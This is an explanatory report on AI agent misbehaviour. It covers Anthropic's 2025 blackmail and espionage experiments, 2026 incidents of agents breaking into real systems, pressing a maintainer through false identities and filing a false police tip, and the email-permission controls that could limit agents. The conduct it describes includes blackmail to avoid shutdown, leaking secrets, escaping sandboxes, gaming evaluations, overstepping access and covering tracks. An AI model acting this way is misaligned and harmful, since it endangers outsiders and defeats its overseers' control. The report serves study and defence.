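# Governing AI agents after misbehaviour: limits on email and other tools, human approval, monitoring and legal duties

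## The 2025 email experiments and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little or no human input between steps. A language model on its own only produces text. The company that trains it (the developer) or the organisation that uses it (the deployer) connects it to software that turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message. This connection makes agents useful, but it also means that a bad choice by the model can affect real mailboxes and people.

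In experiments published in 2025, models with access to a fictional company's email sometimes blackmailed an executive or leaked secrets. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions on real systems. Developers, deployers and governments can respond by cutting an agent's permissions, requiring human approval, monitoring it, retraining or suspending it, or setting legal duties. Knowing how an agent's text becomes an action helps in judging these responses.

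### Agents, tools and permissions

Suppose a firm puts an agent in charge of its customer mailbox, and an employee tells it to answer every complaint about a late delivery that came in this week. The model writes a short request to search the mail for certain dates and words, in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs the search, because the model cannot open the mailbox itself, and adds the results to the text in front of the model. The model then writes requests to open the first message and fetch the order record, drafts a reply, and writes another request to send it to a given address. It then starts on the second complaint, and the employee may see none of this until the work is over.

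A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as an email account, a browser or a database. A tool call is one request by the model to use a tool. Other software carries out the request, so that software can allow, change or block it.

A permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, that sets which data an agent may read and which actions it may take. It holds whatever the model writes, provided that the software around the model is sound. The firm could let its agent search the complaints folder and keep it out of the directors' mail. It could let the agent write drafts but not send them, or send only to customers with an open order. An instruction such as "do not read the directors' mail", by contrast, works only as far as the model follows it. Deployers usually write instructions into the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives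 before any task.

CBS News, in *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, described Claudius, an AI agent that uses Anthropic's model Claude to run a vending machine business in the company's offices. Claudius takes orders from employees over a workplace chat service, negotiates prices, finds suppliers and places orders, while people review its purchase requests. In a simulation before the launch, Claudius went ten days without a sale, closed the business, and then mistook a $2 fee still being charged to its account for a crime. It drafted an urgent email to the FBI's cyber crimes division, but the email was never sent. Permissions and approvals can stop an agent from sending a message even after it has reached a wrong conclusion.

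### The design of the June 2025 study

Anthropic first reported the blackmail in the system card for Claude 4, the technical document released with those models. In June 2025 it published the full study, which covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. The study introduced the term "agentic misalignment" for a model choosing by itself to act harmfully against the organisation that deployed it, in order to reach a goal or avoid replacement. The term does not cover harm that a user requests or that an agent causes by mistake. Anthropic compares agentic misalignment to an insider threat, in which a trusted employee begins to work against their employer.

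The researchers first tested one model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, on a simulated desktop, where it received screenshots and moved a virtual mouse through the email system of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. It played "Alex", an email-oversight agent instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. After handling routine mail, Alex opened a thread in which Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, confirmed that he was ready to shut it down and replace it with NALA, a system with a more global focus. In another thread, a woman told Johnson, who was married, that she had found his tie under her bed. With seven minutes left, the model listed the pros and cons of five options, from accepting the shutdown to telling every employee about the affair. It chose to send Johnson a message that hinted at what it knew and set a deadline, but made no explicit threat.

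Clicking through a desktop was too slow for hundreds of runs on many models, so for the main experiments Anthropic supplied the emails as text, with unrelated company mail mixed in. Alex had access to all corporate communications and could send emails without human approval. *Thought Branches* (2025), a paper on interpreting models' reasoning, includes a prompt adapted from the study. In that version, Summit Bridge deploys Alex to "read emails, write reports and summaries in files, and send emails", and Alex gets a private scratchpad for reasoning before it acts.

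Anthropic varied whether Alex faced a threat of replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's direction. In the runs with a threat, internal emails revealed that the company would decommission Alex later that day and install a new model. In the runs without one, emails stated clearly that Alex would stay. In the runs with a goal conflict, the system prompt gave Alex a goal, usually to serve American interests, and the emails showed management turning towards a global outlook. In the runs without a conflict, Alex had no set goal and no disagreement with management. The runs with neither a threat nor a conflict served as the control condition.

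The researchers also removed the honest ways for Alex to save itself. Emails implied that employees had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, so pleading with him looked useless. The chief executive and the rest of the board were temporarily unreachable, so Alex could not appeal to them. The people next in line for Johnson's job shared his views, so getting him dismissed would not help either. Anthropic limited the options because misbehaviour spread across, say, ten different forms is hard to count, whereas a choice between blackmail and failure gives one number that can be compared across models.

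Aengus Lynch, one of the study's researchers, wrote that he went through hundreds of prompts before Claude blackmailed anyone, and that each added detail helped to funnel the model towards harm. The blogger thezvi reprints his account in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

The second scenario concerned corporate espionage. Alex worked for a military contractor and had access to confidential defence blueprints. Someone who claimed to represent a rival company with the same goals as Alex emailed to ask for the blueprints. In the main version of this test, the contractor guaranteed that it would neither shut Alex down nor restrict it, and Alex could tell from the emails that a leak would gain it no influence. Self-preservation therefore could not explain a leak. Alex also had no specific evidence that the request was genuine, so the test also measured how easily a stranger could get secrets from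 an agent by email.

### How often the models did harm

A language model can give different outputs to the same prompt, so Anthropic ran each model 100 times in each condition. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified the transcripts with the help of some fixed text searches. The table gives Anthropic's reported percentage of runs in which each model blackmailed Johnson or leaked the blueprints.

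| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement threat | Blackmail: replacement threat alone | Espionage: goal conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | about 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
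| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | about 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | about 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 | 44 |

In the control condition, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one of Llama 4 Maverick's hundred runs. Access to compromising emails did not by itself lead the models to blackmail people. There also had to be a threat or a goal conflict, and either was enough.

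The models rank differently from column to column. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs when it had both a goal and a threat, but in practically none when it had the threat alone. It leaked the blueprints in 99% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail with these prompts, though a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%, and it leaked the blueprints in 44% of runs. A deployer who chose the model with the lowest blackmail rate would therefore still have had one that often leaked secrets.

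The counts also cover only the behaviour under test, so they leave out some of the harm. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 sent Johnson no threat but wrote to his wife about the affair, posing as an automated security system and citing a company policy that did not exist. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash told all employees about the affair.

With a hundred runs, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. That is precise enough to distinguish 96% from 51%. But the runs all repeat one prompt, so they don't measure how a model would behave across the range of situations that arise in a real office. Most of the argument about the study concerns this limitation.

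Anthropic also built a third scenario, which it called "extremely contrived". In this scenario, most of the ten models included in the results cancelled an emergency alert in more than half of their runs, leaving a trapped executive to die.

### The dispute over realism

Much of the criticism of the study comes from its own list of limitations. Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually leaves room for something in between. It also acknowledged that the prompts put the important facts close together. A real mailbox might hold one embarrassing message among thousands. Alex found the affair, the shutdown and the deadline together, and may have used the affair because its placement so plainly suggested using it.

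Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, are more sceptical in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers prompted the signs they hoped to see. They accept that the blackmail scenario shows that models can produce harmful behaviour, but think it is weak evidence of how inclined models are to do so or how often it would happen in the world, because nobody knows whether the same behaviour would appear in a less contrived setting. They compare this to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster does not reveal what he would do at home.

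Their general complaint about missing control conditions applies less to this study than to others they discuss, since Anthropic ran a control. But the main comparisons varied the threat and the goal, not the honest options available to Alex, so they cannot show how far the rates would fall if, say, Alex could reach the chief executive.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, criticised the study more bluntly in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times until blackmail was "the only logical result", and that the model was following a form of instruction. He added that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test. The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 bear on that claim.

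Sacks and Lynch broadly agree on the number of attempts. It is less clear whether the model was following an instruction. The runs with the threat alone best test this, because Alex had no goal to serve in them. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of these runs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers them the most damning because, in his view, the model had no higher purpose to justify its actions and acted only to stay switched on. Anthropic is more cautious, saying it could not tell how much self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up each contributed to the behaviour.

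This is complicated by a line in the system prompt that told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. The blogger nostalgebraist, a severe critic of the study, rewrote the threat-alone scenario to look like an ordinary switch from one supplier's model to another's, with calmer and more professional characters. Blackmail fell to one case in 30 runs. But thezvi recounts that nostalgebraist found Claude Opus 4 still schemed very often to keep itself in service, and called this more alarming than the original result. When he deleted the line about goals from one of his variants, the scheming stopped in all ten runs. Lynch replied that in the original scenario the blackmail persists without the line.

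Both findings can be true. These small, informal tests suggest that blackmail, the extreme act, depends heavily on how the scenario is staged, while milder manoeuvring against a replacement needs much less staging. They also show that one ordinary sentence in a prompt can substantially change an agent's conduct. This is a problem for the critics too, because deployers write ordinary sentences into prompts every day.

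Anthropic answers the charge that the experiments were artificial by describing them as a stress test. It deliberately searched for situations in which safety training fails, and it said in 2025 that it knew of no such case in real use and did not expect these scenarios to be common. It argues that a model that blackmails someone in an absurd situation has still failed, because its developer wanted it never to do so. It also argues that the misbehaviour is not just a quirk of Claude, because the researchers had tuned the prompts on two Claude models and most of the other models misbehaved on them too. Anthropic also notes that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that it was in a test, although a model's stated reasoning is an uncertain guide to what drives it.

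The Alignment Forum post *ais will be used in unhinged configurations* argues that real use is stranger than the critics suppose. It points out that deployments contain odd prompting techniques, unusual set-ups and software bugs, so an unrealistic test may resemble some of them better than a tidy one would. This is a reason to take bizarre tests seriously, but the 96% figure is still not an estimate of anything outside the test.

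Not everyone at Anthropic seems to have seen measurement as the main purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A vivid demonstration can still be honest, and this one included caveats, but people repeat a headline rate more often than its caveats. The study shows, more narrowly, that many models could use ordinary email access to blackmail someone or leak information without any instruction from the deployer to do harm. Its comparisons between conditions are better evidence than any single percentage.

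These results all come from models from 2025 or earlier. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, though it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than the Claude models that followed it. They now think that Claude 4 treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from such stories, because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. This explanation partly supports the critics who described the behaviour as role-play, but it should not reassure deployers much, because the email is sent whether or not the model is playing a part.

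### What the study recommends

In the blackmail and espionage scenarios, Alex caused harm by using permissions it already had. The company had given it the mailbox, the blueprints and the ability to send email, and Alex never broke into anything. Some retellings get this wrong. On the same Fox programme, Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said that every model had gone outside its permissions and entered systems without authority. Anthropic recommends three practical steps, each of which removes a different part of the arrangement that made the harm possible.

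One safeguard is to require human oversight and approval of any action with irreversible consequences. Alex could then no longer send emails unsupervised. The message to Johnson would have stayed a draft until a named person read it, and a colleague with no stake in the matter would have quickly recognised it as a threat. For this to work, the deployer has to treat sending an email as irreversible. That is reasonable because the sender can't undo the recipient's having read it, but many offices would find the approval step a nuisance. The choice of approver also matters, because if Alex's drafts had gone to Johnson for approval, he would have seen the threat anyway.

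Anthropic also advises deployers to compare the information a model can reach with what the people it deals with need to know. Alex had access to everything. No one Alex might write to needed to hear about the affair from an email agent, and an agent that could not open Johnson's personal correspondence would have had nothing to threaten him with. Similarly, the outsider who asked for the blueprints had no legitimate reason to see them, and an agent without access to them could not have passed them on. But an agent cannot oversee all of a company's email if it can read only a fraction of it, so the deployer has to decide whether that job is worth giving to an agent.

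The study tested neither measure. In the main experiments, Alex had full access and could send emails without approval, so the case for both measures rests on how tools work. A model cannot quote an email it never received, and a blocked tool call sends nothing. This reasoning is solid for the message to Johnson, but it does not show what an agent would do instead with its remaining tools. Lynch went further and attributed the absence of real cases in mid-2025 to such constraints. He wrote that agents at the time could often read emails but not send them, needed approval for actions or worked in isolated environments, though he gave no figures.

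Anthropic's remaining recommendation is to be cautious about strongly instructing a model to follow particular goals. This addresses the goal conflict, and here the experiments do provide evidence. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, with no threat of replacement, the leak rate ranged from 84% for a goal of individual autonomy to 2% for a goal of putting ethical principles first. When Anthropic removed the assigned goal and left only the threat of replacement, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero, but Claude Opus 4's fell only from 96% to 86%. None of the three recommendations removes the threat of replacement, which any deployer creates each time it plans an upgrade and discusses the plan by email. With a model like Claude Opus 4, a deployer who softened the wording of the goal but left the model's access to the mailbox and its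 ability to send email unchanged would have removed very little of the danger in the blackmail scenario.

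## What agents did to real systems and people in 2026

In the 2025 experiments, Alex threatened a fictional executive through a mailbox it had permission to use. The 2026 cases involve real companies, government websites and people, and in most of them the agent entered systems without permission and threatened no one. Headlines about "rogue AI" group together three kinds of misbehaviour that call for different controls. Coercion means using threats or pressure to make a person act, as Alex did with Johnson. Unauthorised access means entering a system, or taking data from it, without its owner's permission. Unwanted messaging means using a channel already open to the agent, such as email or a web form, to send something nobody wanted sent.

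The table lists the main cases disclosed by developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its third column covers the safeguards developers normally add to a released model, mainly classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. A dash means the accounts discussed below give no detail.

| Case | Model and release | Usual safeguards | Access it held | What it did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
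| Emails, reported in February | Claude Opus 4.6, released | – | Coding and computer-use tools | Sent unauthorised emails in rare instances | – |
| Anthropic evaluation, January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | Hacking exercise with internet access left open by mistake | Broke into third-party systems | Unauthorised access |
| Anthropic evaluation | Claude Opus 4.7, tested before release | Off | Same | Attacked a real company | User data taken, records deleted |
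| Anthropic evaluation | Claude Mythos 5, restricted release | Off | Same | Published malicious code | 15 outside systems ran it; one firm's database entered |
| Anthropic evaluation | Internal research model, no general release planned | Off | Same | Broke into one company's application, then stopped | Unauthorised access |
| Hugging Face, July | Mainly an internal OpenAI research model | Reduced | Test environment meant to have no internet access | Broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | Customer datasets, credentials and a database reached |
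| AISI evaluation, July | Mostly Claude Mythos 5; also GPT-5.6 Sol | Classifiers off | Hacking exercise with internet access allowed | Used false identities to press a software maintainer | None found |
| Philadelphia police, July | Claude Haiku 4.5, released | – | Live web pages | Submitted a false homicide tip | Minimal; the tip went to spam |
| Australian health data portal, disclosed in September | An OpenAI agent | – | – | Hacked the portal | – |

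In the cases with the most serious effects, the agent was working on a hacking exercise with its safeguards off or reduced. These conditions are quite different from those of an office agent that answers customers, which limits what a deployer can infer about everyday risk.

### Unauthorised access

The largest case began inside OpenAI, which was running cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. In these tests, a model attempts a hacking exercise so that its developer can measure how dangerous its skills are. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that most of the activity was driven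 by an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' conduct. It found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They were trying to work out how to get past the evaluation.

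The data the agents reached fits that purpose. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets that appeared to relate to test material, along with internal credentials and one database. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, though Dubach notes that this does not prove the agents couldn't have made one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, and persistence, which it says is valuable but can amplify misalignment. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded its models' alignment had failed as much as its security had.

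Much less is public about the Australian case, in which one of OpenAI's agents hacked a health data portal. OpenAI apologised in September. The Indian Express calls the hack the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website, but does not name the model or say what the agent took. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI also confirmed its agents had meddled with websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. These cases don't yet help anyone judge which control would have worked.

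Anthropic has published far more about its own four incidents. An outside partner had built all the exercises, in which Claude had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

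Four of those runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which each time attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model stole credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data, and rates this the most serious impact of the three incidents then known. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

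Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The repository removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors who install new software to inspect it. The model obtained one vendor's credentials and used them to enter a live database. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

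Of the three kinds of misbehaviour, unauthorised access has by far the strongest evidence. The developers have admitted it, Hugging Face traced it in its own systems, and outside evaluators have found more of it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second testing organisation both found Anthropic and OpenAI models trying to compromise third-party systems in July, sometimes successfully. It is harder to say how often this happens. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four, but in a great many of those runs the model had no outside system to attack.

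### Anthropic's diagnosis and its correction

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). It argued that Claude had been misinformed about the internet and so reasonably took real systems to be part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

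Anthropic has since withdrawn most of this, and now says it should not have relied only on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The September assessment still treats the open internet connection as a necessary cause, but it adds two faults in the models. One is what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

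The evidence for biased reasoning comes mainly from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies rated 79% of these results as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions, and in one of them it reversed that label at the next step.

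Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. At a point shortly before the model committed to publishing the code, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. When Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to publish the code.

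The model's tendency to continue what it has started seems to explain part of this. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was allowed to attack it and almost never checked. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, was partly luck, as the model carried on attacking in most of the replays when Anthropic reran that transcript.

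Anthropic produced these findings about its own products, and language models did much of the grading. The company trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. Its attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's stated belief differed from its real one. However, the revised verdict is harsher on Anthropic than the first, and the company has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

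The diagnosis also distinguishes these incidents from the agentic misalignment in the 2025 study. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents. None of the models tried to avoid replacement or turned against the organisation that ran it. They harmed outsiders while following their prompts too single-mindedly. The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face did coordinate, but they too were working on an evaluation.

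Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its October disclosures make that less reassuring. Engadget describes two tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. When Mythos 5 had to identify the place shown in a photograph, it took data directly from a government map server. In the other task, which was to gather some statistics, it obtained a state agency's data without paying the required fee. These were also evaluations, and the harm was far smaller, but the pattern is similar. Anthropic calls it "persistence". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) explains that the term refers to Claude working around a restriction, instead of stopping, when it cannot complete a task.

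### Unwanted messages

Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, contains the clearest case of an agent misusing email. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes it as saying that "in some rare instances" the model sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. This probably happened during internal pilot use, where the report's next sentence places another behaviour, the aggressive collection of login tokens, but the quoted wording does not confirm it. "Rare" is hard to interpret without the number of emails, their recipients or their contents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to the model's drive to complete its objective by any means, and said that prompting could correct it.

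The false homicide tip is better documented. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model already on general release, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a real form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It was filling in the form as an example task, not reporting a crime it believed it had discovered, so the question in Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* of whether Claude is "a snitch" doesn't fit the incident.

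Claude's instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account, in which Claude was told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, relaying Ars Technica, says instead that the model was told to stop before the final step and sometimes submitted a form because it expected another confirmation page. The Los Angeles Times links that kind of failure to a separate incident on an unnamed government website, so UA.News may have combined the two incidents.

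The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems or compromised their data, so this was not a hack, although news reports covered it alongside several hacks. A tip that looked more credible might have taken up detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

Anthropic's agents also reportedly sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, and the department processed none of them. Entrepreneur attributes this account to Anthropic, while UA.News attributes it to anonymous sources in the New York Times.

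Only a few cases of agents sending unwanted messages have been confirmed. They caused little harm, and nobody has published how often such cases occur. These are also the cases closest to ordinary office work, since sending an email or a form requires no hacking skill. The vending agent Claudius had earlier drafted a message to the FBI, but the draft never left its simulation.

### Coercion of a person

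Of the cases that a developer or public body has confirmed, the AISI evaluation came closest to coercion. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them access to the open internet. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them to run harmful code. AISI told CNN that it had never before seen such severe deception aimed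 at a real person without prompting (Liu and Gold, 2026, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*).

AISI describes deception and social pressure by the agent, but no threat. The maintainer stood to lose nothing by refusing, so an ordinary code review was enough to stop the agent. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

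These runs are a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen elsewhere. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, but most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent trials. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is also unsure how far the model understood that the people were real.

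The closest case to blackmail outside a test involves Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that he turned down a contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then searched his past work and published an article accusing him of acting out of ego and fear of competition. It later apologised. Shambaugh believes that nobody ordered the attack, though a user may have shaped the agent's personality. The article harmed, or at least was meant to harm, his reputation, but the case differs from blackmail because the agent published without first making a threat or offering a bargain.

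Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch, reports one account of workplace blackmail by an agent. Barmak Meftah, a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures, said that when an employee tried to stop an agent from doing something, it searched the employee's mailbox, found compromising emails and threatened to send them to the board. The story closely resembles Anthropic's experiment. It may have happened, but the account is hearsay, Meftah named no company, and nobody has published records. He also has an interest in the subject, because his firm has invested in Witness AI, which sells protection against misbehaving agents.

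By early October 2026, no confirmed case of an agent blackmailing someone in ordinary use had been reported. David Sacks's statement that nobody had seen the blackmail outside a test was therefore still correct. It would not hold for harmful conduct in general, because agents had by then broken into real companies and tried to deceive real people.

The absence of known cases is only modest evidence of safety. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, which in 2025 also reported no known real case, says most AI developers would prefer to keep quiet about such behaviour, and a victim of blackmail has even more reason to. Laboratory tests cannot easily settle the matter either. Anthropic declined to publish full results from its blackmail scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). Nine months later, the same model sent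 the Philadelphia police the witness statement it had invented.

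## Limiting what an agent can read, send and reach

Alex, the mailbox agent in Anthropic's 2025 study, did harm with permissions its fictional company had given it. Several agents in the 2026 incidents used an internet connection left open by mistake. In both cases, the most direct response is to remove access the agent does not need. Under the principle security engineers call least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its current task requires, and only for as long as it needs them.

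The rule works regardless of why a model misbehaves. Researchers still disagree about whether Alex was protecting itself, following a hint in its prompt or acting out a story, but a mail server blocks a forbidden message in all three cases. According to Nylas, a company that sells email software to developers, when a program connects to a mailbox, the mail provider issues it a token, a string of characters that works like a key, with the permissions the user granted. The provider rejects any request outside those permissions, so a program with a read-only token cannot send mail.

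### The parts of an email permission

Giving an agent access to email involves several choices. The deployer has to decide which mailboxes the agent may read, and whether it sees whole messages or only details such as the sender and date. The deployer also has to decide whether the agent may send messages or only draft them, and, if it may send them, to which addresses and how many a day. The remaining choices are when the access ends and whose name appears on the messages.

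The table shows which of these choices a deployer can make with the standard permissions for Gmail and for Microsoft's business email.

| Choice | Gmail | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Which mailboxes | The mailbox of the user who grants access | One user's, those shared with that user, or all; administrators can select particular mailboxes |
| Message details without the text | Yes | Yes |
| One folder only | No | No |
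| Drafting without sending | No | Yes |
| Sending without reading | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen recipients only | Not in the permission | Not in the permission; needs a separate mail rule |
| Number of messages | Not in the permission | Not in the permission |
| Access only while the user is active | For add-ons inside Gmail | For permissions tied to a signed-in user |
| Whose name | The user's | The user's, someone else's on their behalf, or any user's |

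Gmail has no permission that lets an agent draft emails without also letting it send them, although a draft-only agent is the obvious compromise between full email access and none. The relevant entry in Google's list of permissions is "Manage drafts and send emails". Google's reference page for creating a draft lists three permissions, any of which is enough, and all three also allow sending. A program can, however, get permission to send emails without being able to read the mailbox.

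Google classes the send-only permission as "sensitive" and the drafting permission as "restricted", a stricter category that requires developers to pass a security assessment if they store the data on servers. The categories reflect how much of a user's data a program can read, and a send-only program cannot read any of the mailbox. This makes sense as protection against data theft, but a developer building a cautious drafting assistant faces more scrutiny than one whose program only sends email.

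Microsoft's email has separate permissions for drafting and sending. Mail.ReadWrite lets a program create, read, change and delete mail, but sending requires Mail.Send. An office that uses Microsoft's email can therefore let an agent write drafts and rely on the mail server to stop it from sending them. But because Mail.ReadWrite includes deletion, the agent could still delete a customer's complaint or an email saying that the agent will be replaced.

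Which mailboxes an agent can reach depends on how it runs. Microsoft's delegated permissions let a program act for a signed-in user. Its application permissions are for programs that run by themselves in the background, as many agents do, and they cover every mailbox in the organisation until an administrator narrows them. The application version of the Mail.Send permission lets a program send mail as any user, so an agent set up to answer complaints could write in the chief executive's name.

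Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains how an administrator can restrict a program to a chosen group of mailboxes. The new grant adds to any earlier one, so the agent can still read every mailbox if nobody removes an old organisation-wide permission. Microsoft's test command ignores those older grants, so it can report that a mailbox is outside the agent's limits when the agent still has access to it. Changes take effect after 30 minutes to two hours, with the longer delays for programs in active use. In Anthropic's desktop demonstration, Alex had seven minutes left before its shutdown, so cutting its permissions then would probably have been too late.

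Neither company offers a permission limited to a single folder. A deployer who wants an agent to read only complaints has to send them to a separate mailbox, or write software that fetches the complaints and passes only those to the model.

The permissions do not limit recipients either. In *Management Scope*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Rising Flight (2025) asked how to restrict a program to four approved recipients. According to the accepted answer, Microsoft's access controls govern which mailbox a program uses, not whom it writes to. Limiting recipients takes a separate mail flow rule, which rejects any message sent or copied from that mailbox to an address outside the list. An AI-generated answer on the same page recommended one of the mailbox controls instead. If the accepted answer is right, an administrator who followed the AI's advice would have believed the program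 was restricted when it could still write to anyone. The accepted answer is not official documentation, but it agrees with Microsoft's descriptions of the permissions.

The mail flow rule identifies the agent by the address it sends from, so it is practical only if the agent has its own mailbox. If the agent used an employee's address, the rule would also block the employee's mail.

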